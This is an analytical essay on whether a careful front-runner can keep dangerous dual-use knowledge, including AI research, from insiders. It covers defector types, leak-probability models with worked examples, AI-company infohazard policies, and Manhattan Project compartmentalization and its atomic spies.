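# Dual-use information control: can the careful side in a technology race keep dangerous knowledge from people who may later misuse it?

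## The problem: useful knowledge, trusted people and later misuse

Dual-use information is knowledge that helps people solve a problem or defend against a danger but also helps them cause harm. Examples include bomb physics, the weaknesses of a cipher, the genome of a dangerous virus and the methods for training an advanced AI system. Governments, companies and research groups try to control this knowledge by choosing who may learn it, dividing the work so that few people see all of it, and punishing those who pass it on.

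Suppose twenty engineers are building a powerful new technology and believe that a less careful competitor is about two years behind them. They discover a way in which the technology can fail catastrophically. Anyone who understands the failure well enough to prevent it also understands how to cause it. Twenty people cannot fix the flaw before the competitor catches up, but two hundred might, so the group hires more people and brings in a university department and an allied government. Each newcomer speeds up the repair but may also, in five or fifteen years, sell the knowledge, take it to the competitor or use it. If the group stays small to avoid that risk, the flaw will still be there when the competitor catches up.

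The newcomers are insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), applies the word to anyone who "has or had" authorized access to an organization's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, repair staff and people who left years ago. In a technology race the term must be broader, covering any person, organization or state with legitimate access to restricted information. An insider defects by turning against the purpose for which that access was granted, whether by leaking, spying, joining a rival or misusing the knowledge.

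A leak is the passage of restricted information to someone not authorized to have it, whatever the motive. Many leaks involve no defection, since a mistyped email address is enough to cause one. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (Lang, 2022) presents a ranking, adapted from an earlier study, in which careless and negligent insiders outnumber malicious ones. It adds that the rare spies and terrorists typically do the worst damage. Defection can also happen without a leak, when an insider tells nobody and uses the knowledge himself.

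### Five kinds of defector

A spy who joins an organization to steal from it is hostile from the first day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, gives the current example of applicants who use stolen identities and AI-generated images to get remote IT jobs. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, is a mixed case because he was already a committed communist when he received his clearance.

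More often, a member is loyal at first and changes later. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014), written for managers of nuclear sites, describes the case of Beant Singh, a long-serving Sikh bodyguard and a personal favorite of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. In June 1984, her government sent forces against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving Sikh guards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because she could not claim to be secular while removing one community from her own house. In October, Singh and a newer guard killed her. Screening Singh when he was hired could not have detected a grievance he did not yet have.

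Motives for espionage change, as convictions do. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Herbig (2017) examined 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses after 1947. Money was a motive for 45 percent of those who began in the 1980s and for 28 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. In the later group, divided loyalties were the second most common motive, at 22 percent, and 68 percent received no payment. An employer who watches only for debts and sudden wealth will miss many of them.

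An employee who leaves for a rival may not break any law or feel disloyal. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) lists headhunting beside reverse engineering as a normal way for firms to learn from competitors. He also mentions the usual defenses, such as nondisclosure agreements and pay schemes that discourage people from leaving. AI researchers routinely move between competing companies. Some departures are less innocent. A. Q. Khan took what he had learned at a European uranium-enrichment contractor home to Pakistan. Dismissals carry a risk too, and CISA's revised insider threat guide now has material on involuntary departures, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

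A partner organization or state can also change course. An ally might receive designs for a joint defense project and, ten years later, have a new government and a different enemy. Screening individuals does little to prevent this, because the partner's engineers may all be loyal to their own state.

Finally, the leaders themselves can defect. CISA's general definition of an insider threat is based on harm to the organization, so it fits poorly when leaders use the organization's knowledge against everyone else. Leaders also run the controls meant to prevent misuse. Bunn and Sagan make a related point about guards, who accounted for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities in one database. They warn managers not to assume that more guards mean more security.

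### Why later changes are hard to stop

A background check describes a person at one point in time. Lang reports that of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War, all but one, Ana Montes, seem to have entered government service without intending to betray it. On this account, the screeners were mostly right about the people they admitted, who developed money troubles, grievances or divided loyalties afterwards.

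The figure is probably less clear-cut than it looks. Herbig's cases include Edward Buchanan, who offered secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union while still an Air Force trainee and planned to start spying once his clearance came through. He may have enlisted with no intention of spying, but he had turned before he had any secrets to sell. A larger problem is that researchers can study only the spies who were caught, as Wilder (2017) concedes in *The Psychology of Espionage*, and a trained agent who joined under orders may well be harder to catch than a clerk who telephones an embassy. Still, enough known spies turned after joining that screening people at entry cannot be the main defense.

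Even an accurate test for future spies would mostly flag loyal people, because spying is so rare. Wilder finds three conditions in self-interested spies: a troubled personality, an acute personal crisis and an easy opportunity. But many people meet this description and never spy. Lang compares the 200 or so convicted spies with the more than 20 million people who held clearances over the same period, which gives a rate of about 1 in 100,000. Suppose a test flags nine out of ten future spies and wrongly flags only one loyal person in a hundred. Among a million cleared people, about ten will spy. The test would flag nine of them along with roughly 10,000 loyal people, so fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged would ever spy. An agency cannot dismiss 10,000 specialists to remove nine spies, especially if it recruited them because it was short of expertise.

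Checking more often helps somewhat. For decades US agencies reinvestigated holders of top-secret clearances every five years and relied in between largely on what people reported about themselves. Some convicted spies said that they had treated the interval as free time for misbehavior, and planned to leave before the next review. INSA (2020), the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, argues for continuous evaluation on the ground that insider threats are "not just hired; they are grown". But continuous evaluation depends on signs, and coercion may produce none. Bunn and Sagan describe the robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, where the vault opened only if two managers acted together. The thieves took the families of two managers hostage. (Prosecutors later charged one manager with complicity, and a court acquitted him.)

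Even an early warning comes too late to protect what the person already knows. Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, distinguishes access to information from its acquisition. A thief who steals a diary has access to its contents, and he acquires them when he reads it. An employer can end access by cancelling a badge and taking back a laptop, but it can't remove what the person has already learned. Lang cites a study of stolen sensitive material in which eleven people memorized the information and handed it over later, without carrying out any document or device. Others prepare to lose access by taking documents home. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed who resented his retirement terms, took home classified papers on naval stealth and anti-submarine programs, and later offered them for $100,000 to buyers who turned out to be the FBI.

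Knowledge differs most from dangerous material in how hard its theft is to detect and undo. A guard can weigh uranium, notice a shortage and, with luck, recover what is missing. Copying information leaves no shortage to notice, and recovering the copy does not make the thief forget what it contained.

### Data, ideas and attention

How much an insider can carry away depends on the form the dangerous knowledge takes. Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by how the information travels, and three of his types matter most for keeping secrets.

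A data hazard is a risk from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Such information is the easiest type to protect because it is stored in documents and on disks, which an organization can lock up, count and divide among several people.

An idea hazard needs no such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, from which a suitably prepared developer can work out the rest. Sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed, because they no longer have to wonder whether they are wasting their money. Everyone who sees a working device therefore learns part of the secret. People can also carry ideas in their heads, so a search at the gate can't stop them from getting out.

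An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to information does harm, even though the information may already be public. Someone who wants to do harm faces a huge number of possible methods, most of them poor, and gains a great deal from learning which few are worth trying. Bostrom argues that the better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. A list of priorities for defense can serve as a list of targets, even if every item on it was already public. Clumsy secrecy also draws attention, since an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

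The twenty engineers in the opening case hold all three. Their test results are data, their explanation of the failure is an idea, and outsiders can see where to look because the engineers have suddenly hired 180 people to work on one component.

Bostrom also classifies hazards by their effects. An enemy hazard exists when an enemy "or potential enemy" grows stronger by obtaining information, and a potential enemy may be a partner today. A competitiveness hazard exists when a rival gains ground, even without ill will. A development hazard comes from progress in a field, regardless of who is competing in it. Bostrom suggests that in an arms race, the rate of leakage may rise with the size of the technological gap, so that a country can keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. If so, inventing new generations faster does not lengthen the lead, and both sides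 reach more destructive weapons sooner. Bostrom offers no measurements for this argument, but it means that a careful front-runner cannot assume that moving faster will make it safer.

### Who counts as a good actor

The discussion so far has assumed that the side holding the secret is the careful side. Holders of secrets generally see themselves that way. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, describes the ordinary moral view of espionage, in which a spy who works for us is "good" and one who works against us is "bad", though they do the same things. Bostrom notes that information that lets the police arrest a criminal is a hazard from the criminal's point of view. Herbig describes Marc Knapp, who tried to sell American military equipment to a man he believed was buying it for Iran, and who thought of himself as "leveling the playing field".

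Organizations that see their staff as a carefully screened elite tend to stress loyalty because it helps morale, and Bunn and Sagan observe that they sometimes gain from encouraging the belief that competitors' staff are less loyal. Two rival laboratories can therefore each sincerely conclude, from similar evidence, that they must stay ahead because the other is reckless. The case for secrecy fails unless at least one of them is right. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues recommend that AI companies restrict what they publish, partly to slow the race and keep incautious developers behind. They acknowledge that this relies on the leading companies being relatively responsible, and that concentrating power in a few firms could otherwise be undesirable.

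A project's purpose can also change. Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. According to Bostrom, Richard Feynman later thought that he had been right to join but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany would lose the war without having built a bomb. If defection means turning against the purpose for which a person gained access, it is hard to say who defected once that purpose was gone. A scientist who left in 1945 would have been consistent with his reason for joining. Calling someone a defector therefore means that they changed direction, not that they were wrong to do so.

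### Four quantities

The twenty engineers' decision about whether to hire their 180 colleagues depends first on how likely insiders are to defect. The rate of 1 in 100,000 is a lower bound because it leaves out uncaught spies, employees who join competitors, and allied states that change their policy. It also comes from people vetted by governments, and most companies cannot match that vetting. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what AI companies should tell regulators, notes that even leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

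How soon outsiders would rediscover a secret limits the harm a leak can do. If a competitor will find the same thing in eighteen months, an insider who sells it today gives it to outsiders eighteen months early. If nobody else would find it for thirty years, even a small yearly chance of defection adds up over that time, and a leak does far more harm.

What a defector can do with the knowledge varies even more. Müller imagines a method for killing all life on Earth at once. If thousands of people knew such a secret, even one defector would be too many. Most dangerous knowledge is harder to use because the defector also needs materials, equipment, money and skilled help. A lone employee who can do nothing with a design may have to find a state willing to provide these, and the design can be very useful to a government.

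The last quantity is the harm secrecy does to those who keep it. Restricting information can shut out the researchers who would have found the flaws, as Wasil and colleagues concede. It also gives insiders a private stake in keeping things closed. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the chief source of power for many who have it, and that a unilateral policy of openness, at least in peacetime, would make a country militarily stronger. However, Wasil and colleagues point out that a group can publish a withheld finding later but cannot take back a published one. This is a good reason to hesitate before publishing, but a weaker reason to go on withholding, because the group also cannot recover the time outsiders could have spent looking for flaws.

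## How the risk of a leak grows with people and time

A group keeps a secret only if every member keeps it. Suppose each person stays silent with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that all n of them stay silent is then q^n. If q is 99 percent, the twenty engineers in the opening case have an 82 percent chance of keeping their secret. If they hire 180 equally reliable colleagues, the chance falls to 13 percent.

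Each extra person adds slightly less risk than the one before, because someone may already have leaked the secret. The first person adds one percentage point, and the two-hundredth adds about a seventh of a point. Refusing one more person therefore reduces the risk much less for a group that has already told hundreds of people than for a group of five.

### A company policy based on the formula

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) uses this formula to explain why an AI company should not tell its whole staff everything. Conjecture did research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and worried that its findings would also help others build more powerful systems sooner. If each person is 99 percent likely to keep all the company's dangerous secrets, there is a 74 percent chance that all thirty people in a group will keep them. At 95 percent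 the chance falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent to 4 percent. The company concludes that secrets shared with everyone will leak. The 95 and 90 percent cases support that conclusion, but the 99 percent case doesn't really, and all three percentages are examples, not measurements.

The policy mainly limits n, the number of people who know, because a company can count people more easily than it can measure their character. It sorts projects into secret, private and public. For a secret project, an access document names everyone who knows about it, and existing members can object to a new name. Private information is shared with a more loosely defined group, such as the staff of Conjecture and one other laboratory. The exact size of such a group is unknown, and the policy tells staff to use this level sparingly. Staff may share public information with anyone, and the company assumes that it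 can never take such information back.

Conjecture applies these levels to whole projects because staff can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. Some harmless material becomes secret as a result. A new project that could conceivably advance AI capabilities starts as secret, and its members share information by word of mouth where they can. All members of a secret project and an "infohazard coordinator" must agree before it can become private.

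Conjecture's coordinator, initially the head of the company, knows every secret, so a single lapse by the coordinator could expose all of them. Conjecture can't bring its total risk below the coordinator's own, however finely it divides the rest of its staff.

According to the policy, people can also keep a secret more easily for a month than for ten years, but the formula q^n doesn't include time. Someone with a 99 percent chance of staying silent in any given month has only a 30 percent chance of staying silent for ten years.

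### Adding time

To include time, we can replace q with a hazard rate p, the chance that a person who has not yet leaked will do so in a given year. The chance that n people all stay silent for t years is then (1 − p)^(n × t). People and years count equally in this formula, so 20 people who know a secret for 10 years create the same risk as 200 people who know it for 1 year.

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a model of this kind to ask whether a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could stay hidden. His formula for a group of constant size is:

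L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

L is the chance that the secret has come out by year t, and N is the number of people who know it. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them leaks in a single year. The exponential converts this yearly rate into the chance of a leak within t years. When p is small and the group is not enormous, this gives almost the same result as the simpler formula.

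Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that insiders exposed. The first was PRISM, the National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, long after penicillin became available. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by the time each secret came out, and solved for p.

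| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate so that his estimates would favor conspirators. At that rate, a group can keep its risk of exposure below 5 percent for five years with up to 2,531 members, for ten years with up to 1,257, and for a century with up to 125. At the FBI rate, the limit for ten years is about 21 people.

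For the 200 engineers, the modeled chance of exposure within ten years is less than 1 percent at the lowest rate and 38 percent at the highest. That range is too wide to support a decision about whether to hire 180 people.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error, because Grimes had applied the formula for a constant group to groups that shrink as their members die. In one example, where the group halved every ten years, the calculated chance that the secret had come out rose to 12 percent after 14 years and then fell. nmrqip (2016), a reader of the journal's website, pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this chance can never fall, and compared the result to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk year by year. The results for constant groups, on which his conclusions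 rested, did not change.

Under the corrected formula, an employer can slow the growth of risk by shrinking the group, but cannot remove the risk it has already run. Former staff also still count. Suppose a firm keeps 200 people on a project and replaces 30 of them every year. After ten years, 500 people know the secret, and together they have known it for about 3,500 person-years, instead of the 2,000 the firm would get by multiplying 200 staff by ten years.

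Groups can also grow while they hold a secret. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the corrected model to an imaginary plot among public health bodies with about 53,000 employees. The plot reached an even chance of exposure after 171 weeks, but after only 50 weeks when he included the fast-growing number of scientists publishing on the disease.

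This second paper also shows how much the results for very large groups depend on the unit of time. The part in square brackets can't exceed one, so when time is measured in years, the model can't reach a 95 percent chance of exposure in less than about three years. In 2016 Grimes estimated 3.17 years for a plot among 714,000 drug company employees, but in 2021, measuring time in weeks, he estimated 45 weeks for a plot among 887,000. The choice of unit hardly matters for a group of a few hundred at his lowest leak rate.

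### Problems with the estimates

The data include only secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that nobody can work out how often secrets get out without knowing how many have stayed hidden, and nobody can know that. Suppose ten programs like PRISM each ran for six years and only one leaked. Someone who studied only that one, and assumed as Grimes did that its chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by the time it leaked, would put the leak rate almost seven times too high.

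Grimes accepted that this bias might exist, but thought his generous head counts more than made up for it. For PRISM he counted the entire staff of the NSA. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the real number could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a leak rate a hundred times higher. The two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. Another commenter in nmrqip's thread objected that three cases can't give a general rate when one differs from the others more than fiftyfold. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, which is true but does not help much with a decision.

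Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and two NSA employees also came forward. Little changed until Snowden produced proof. This is a good objection to a model of public scandals, but it matters less for dangerous technical knowledge, because a rival laboratory that obtains a working method can test it without convincing the public. A private sale may also never become known, so it would not appear in a collection of scandals.

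The three cases also give reason to doubt that p stays constant. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, first wrote several hundred letters to his superiors. Peter Buxtun repeatedly raised concerns about the Tuskegee study before the story came out. Both men became more likely to take their complaints outside as their organizations ignored them, so an organization's handling of complaints probably changes its leak rate. Both were also protesting against wrongdoing, so staff who think a secret is justified have less reason to do what they did. But someone who wants money has the same reason to sell the secret either way.

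### How many people to tell

An organization could prevent leaks by telling nobody, but it tells people because they may solve the problem. The right number of people to tell depends on how the chance of solving the problem compares with the chance of a leak. The following example uses invented numbers.

Each person who learns the secret has a 10 percent chance of solving the problem and a 2 percent chance of leaking. One solution is enough, and so is one leak. If a solution is worth 1 and a leak costs C, the expected value of telling n people is:

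(1 − 0.9^n) − C × (1 − 0.98^n)

| People told | Chance of a solution | Chance of a leak | Value if a leak costs 2 | Value if a leak costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| 11 | 69% | 20% | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 0.21 | −1.12 |
| 40 | 99% | 55% | −0.12 | −2.34 |

If each person has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 2% chance of leaking, and a leak does twice as much harm as a solution does good, the best group size is 11. A new person helps only if nobody else would have solved the problem, and does harm only if nobody else would have leaked. The eleventh person therefore adds 0.1 × 0.9^10, or 0.0349, in benefit and 2 × 0.02 × 0.98^10, or 0.0327, in harm. The twelfth would add 0.0314 in benefit and 0.0320 in harm. The added benefit shrinks faster than the added harm because a large group has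 probably found the solution already but may well have avoided a leak so far.

If a leak does six times as much harm as a solution does good, telling even the first person adds 0.10 in benefit and 0.12 in harm. The balance is worse for each later person, so it is best to tell nobody.

Misjudging the harm from a leak matters far more here than getting n slightly wrong. If the harm is 2, the best n is 11, but any n from 8 to 15 gives nearly the same value. If the harm is 4, the best n falls to 3.

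In this model, telling the first person is worthwhile only if the chance that he solves the problem is greater than the chance that he leaks multiplied by C, the cost of a leak relative to the value of a solution. With a 10 percent chance of a solution and Grimes's highest leak rate over ten years, the harm from a leak would have to be about 41 times the value of a solution before silence became the best choice. At his lowest rate, it would have to be about 2,400 times as great. Someone who accepts the lowest rate will therefore share nearly anything that would not cause a catastrophe if it leaked. But a ratio of 2,400 is not absurd for knowledge that could kill millions of people, and telling even very reliable colleagues may then be too risky.

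The example leaves out several factors. A manager will usually pick the ablest people first, so the benefit of hiring falls faster than the formula implies. If a solution removes the flaw completely, a later leak may do little harm, which favors telling more people early. Dividing the secret can reduce what each person can leak. A secret that outsiders will soon rediscover is worth less effort to protect.

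An organization can also choose a different n for each thing it knows. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes this for how the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, share information with their counterparts abroad. They would share testing standards and lessons on running an institute by default, because a leak of these would do little damage. They would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, which would help more institutes run tests but could also help someone misuse a model. They would withhold model weights, a trained model's learned numbers, by default, though they might share some sensitive information with a single trusted ally. Thurnherr rates risks and benefits only in broad terms, which is probably all the evidence on leak rates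 can support.

### When insiders do not act independently

All these calculations assume that people leak independently of one another. That assumption can fail because colleagues often share an ideology, a circle of friends or a grievance against their employer.

A shared cause can make a leak less likely if each person's average chance of leaking stays the same. If thirty people each have a 1 percent chance of leaking and act independently, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one of them leaks. If instead each person's chance is normally 0.5 percent, but there is a 5 percent chance that their employer does something most of them find outrageous and raises it to 10.5 percent, the average is still 1 percent. The chance of at least one leak, however, falls to 18 percent. When the employer does do something outrageous, a leak is almost certain, and about three people leak on average.

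This matters most for controls that rely on one insider to stop another. Suppose two people must act together to remove a file. The chance that both are willing is 1 in 10,000 if their willingness is independent, but about 1 in 1,700 with the shared grievance. Indira Gandhi's two guards planned her murder together, so neither acted as a check on the other. Bunn and Sagan add that Pervez Musharraf, while president of Pakistan, narrowly survived at least two assassination attempts by serving members of his own armed forces working with al-Qaeda.

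A shared grievance can leave the average risk unchanged, but recruitment by a colleague or relative raises it. In Herbig's study, 67 of the offenders began spying in 1990 or later. Sixty percent of these volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy, and 40 percent were recruited. Family or friends brought in 40 percent of the recruits, or roughly one in six of the 67 offenders, and foreign intelligence services brought in the rest. A laboratory that hires its employees' friends gets people someone can vouch for, but it also makes it easier for one defector to recruit another.

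The volunteers fit the assumption of independence better, though not perfectly. Disgruntlement and the wish to please someone were roughly tied as the third most common motive in the recent group, and an employer that treats one person badly may be treating others the same way. Foreign intelligence services create a different link, because they choose whom to approach and will presumably try hardest where the secret is most valuable. A leak is therefore likely to be more probable where it would do more harm, but the worked example treats probability and harm as separate.

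Three-quarters of the recent offenders passed information before anyone stopped them. Nearly all the convicted spies in Lang's count seem to have changed after joining, so an organization could lower its leak rate by noticing such changes. Bunn and Sagan explain that managers often miss them, partly because of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a likable employee is also trustworthy. Formal tests can fail too, as they did when Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests.

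Their most detailed example is Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who shot and killed thirteen people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Over several years he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors, and a counterterrorism task force had obtained his emails to a foreign terrorist. Removing an officer was slow and difficult, and the Army wanted to keep people with his specialty. His supervisors gave him positive evaluations despite very poor work, partly because the Army was short of mid-ranking officers. The Army kept its more detailed files on an officer's behavior at his local post and destroyed them when he moved on.

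Several people had therefore seen the signs, but the same pressures discouraged each of them from acting. It is a mistake to count five supervisors as five independent chances to catch a defector, just as it is to count thirty colleagues as thirty independent risks. Supervisors' reluctance to act is a particular danger for a group in a technology race, because the specialists it most needs to keep are often the ones who know the most.

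## Dividing a secret among people: the Manhattan Project and its spies

An organization that cannot tell which of its specialists will betray it can still compartmentalize information, so that each of them learns only what the job requires. A machinist who knows the shape of one component but not its purpose can betray only the shape. The Manhattan Project applied this principle to tens of thousands of workers during the Second World War. Even so, at least three people at its bomb laboratory passed secrets to the Soviet Union, and none of them was caught before the war ended.

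### Groves's rule and the Los Alamos exception

The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces the project's strict compartmentalization to June 1940, before the Army joined, when the government's uranium committee came under military security regulations that required it. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over the project in 1942, applied it to a workforce spread across the country. Under the need-to-know rule, even a cleared worker could see a document only if he needed the information for his own task.

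According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Groves alone knew the whole project, much as Conjecture's infohazard coordinator knows every secret there.

Scientists disliked the rule, and it was relaxed most at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a bargain between Groves and the laboratory's director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Oppenheimer insisted that people inside the laboratory be free to talk to one another, and in return he accepted tight controls on contact with the outside. Groves had first wanted to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer did not much mind the uniforms, but many of the scientists he was recruiting did,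 and Groves dropped them.

By June 1943 Oppenheimer had set out the laboratory's rules on information in a memo. Anyone could have access to written material if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could release particular items, and division leaders could recommend general access for any cleared person. Oppenheimer did not restrict conversation, but he urged people to think before they spoke. Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, describes the memo as a middle ground between the total exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's "stifling" compartments.

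Groves and Oppenheimer kept arguing about how much information to share. Groves complained that the weekly colloquium covered too much of the project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientific staff to it but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos badly needed this information.

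### What ignorance cost

Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* gives the best-known example of the harm compartmentalization could do. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, engineers were preparing to separate the uranium a bomb needs from the far more common kind. Senior staff knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the people under them did not know what they were working on. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring the purity of the product, but the staff kept getting the measurements wrong. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army objected that information about the bomb had to stay in one place, but he eventually went.

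Segrè saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes, he asked whether it would explode. Army officers had worked out that the plant would never hold enough purified uranium for a bomb, so they had assumed it was safe. They did not know that a far smaller quantity of uranium can start a reaction in water, and that the reaction can kill people nearby. According to Feynman, the Army's first response was that nobody should have told the workers anything, because now they were upset.

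Oppenheimer had two groups calculate how much material could safely accumulate, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge. He found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without the physics behind them. Feynman refused, saying that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were told the physics. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and let him explain. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and the engineers designed the new plant so that no single stuck valve would cause an accident.

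Feynman told this story decades later, with himself as the hero, and he probably polished the dialogue. But the boxes illustrate a real problem. A worker who knows only his own room can follow every rule about it and still contribute to an accident involving the room next door. Need-to-know rules also assume that whoever sets them knows what each worker needs to know, but the officers who set them at Oak Ridge did not understand the danger themselves.

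Compartments slowed work down too. The Army had sent young men with engineering ability to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them what the numbers meant. Their group solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them what the project was. They began working nights without supervision and inventing better methods, and solved nine problems in the next three months. Learning the purpose of their work probably does not account for the whole ninefold gain in speed, because Feynman had also replaced a manager who had stopped supervising anyone, and the group had learned to run several problems through the machines at once.

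Those young men belonged to the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, as did David Greenglass, one of the three known spies at Los Alamos. Explaining the work to the whole detachment would have made its members more productive, but Greenglass would also have learned more.

### Three spies in one laboratory

Greenglass was an Army machinist. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) says he spent a few weeks at Oak Ridge in 1944 before moving to Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by compressing its core. The colloquium was closed to technicians, but he could describe what he worked on. Pruitt reports on the History channel's website that in mid-1945 Greenglass handed over a hand-drawn sketch and notes on the implosion bomb. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, had recruited him, and Greenglass's wife, Ruth, carried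 messages between the two men. Greenglass later explained that he had been "young, stupid, and immature" but a good communist.

The physicist Theodore Hall was the youngest scientist at the laboratory. In 1944, when he was 19, he offered his services to the Soviet Union, and he passed on information about implosion and other aspects of the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what the atomic spies might teach AI developers, uses notes taken in the KGB's archives to explain his reasons. Hall thought only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon. Since nobody could take it away from other countries, he wanted the Soviet Union to keep up with the work so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Half a century later he again defended himself by appealing to the balance of power, suggesting that an American monopoly might have led to atomic war.

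Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the most detailed information. He came to Los Alamos with the British mission of nineteen scientists, joined the Theoretical Division and, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, worked on implosion problems. By then he had been spying for more than two years. As a student in Germany he had left the Social Democrats for the Communists because he thought they had failed to oppose Hitler effectively. In his confession he described a kind of compartment in his mind that let one part of him be at ease with his colleagues while another part spied on them. Feynman, a friend from the dormitory, borrowed Fuchs's car to drive to Albuquerque when his wife died, not knowing that Fuchs used it to take secrets to Santa Fe.

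The three men were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew that the other two were spying. In the leak model's terms, they shared a cause that made each of them more likely to defect, but they did not recruit one another.

The evidence is mixed on whether Oppenheimer's exception to the need-to-know rule was to blame for the leaks, as Groves could have argued. Fuchs and Greenglass worked on implosion, so they would have known much of what they passed on even under a strict rule. Hall's case supports Groves better. His reports also covered methods of separating uranium, which was done at other sites. This suggests that more information circulated at Los Alamos than he needed for his job.

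Compartments also protect a project less when one spy service has sources in several of them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* lists plant designs for Oak Ridge from one spy, data on a Canadian reactor from another and material on plutonium from a third, unidentified spy. Fewer than one in a thousand of the project's employees gave Moscow about 10,000 pages in all. Groves had divided the work so that few people could see how the parts fit together, but Soviet intelligence could collect the parts and give them to physicists who knew how to combine them.

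### How the project missed them

The project's security officers dealt mostly with careless people. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *AHF* column reports about 1,500 minor offenders, including a contractor who left a classified file at a train station, while nobody suspected Fuchs, Hall or Greenglass. Aftergood (2014) found, in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, that the project's internal history claimed in 1944 that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Fuchs was already at Los Alamos that year, and Hall made contact with Soviet intelligence in November.

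Groves later told Congress that his security system had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people. It had also tried to keep Congress from learning about the project. Responsibility for catching spies was split between the FBI and Army intelligence, which were hostile to each other. They did have successes. In 1943 they learned of Soviet approaches to physicists at Berkeley, put the men under surveillance and drafted some of them into the Army to get them away from sensitive work.

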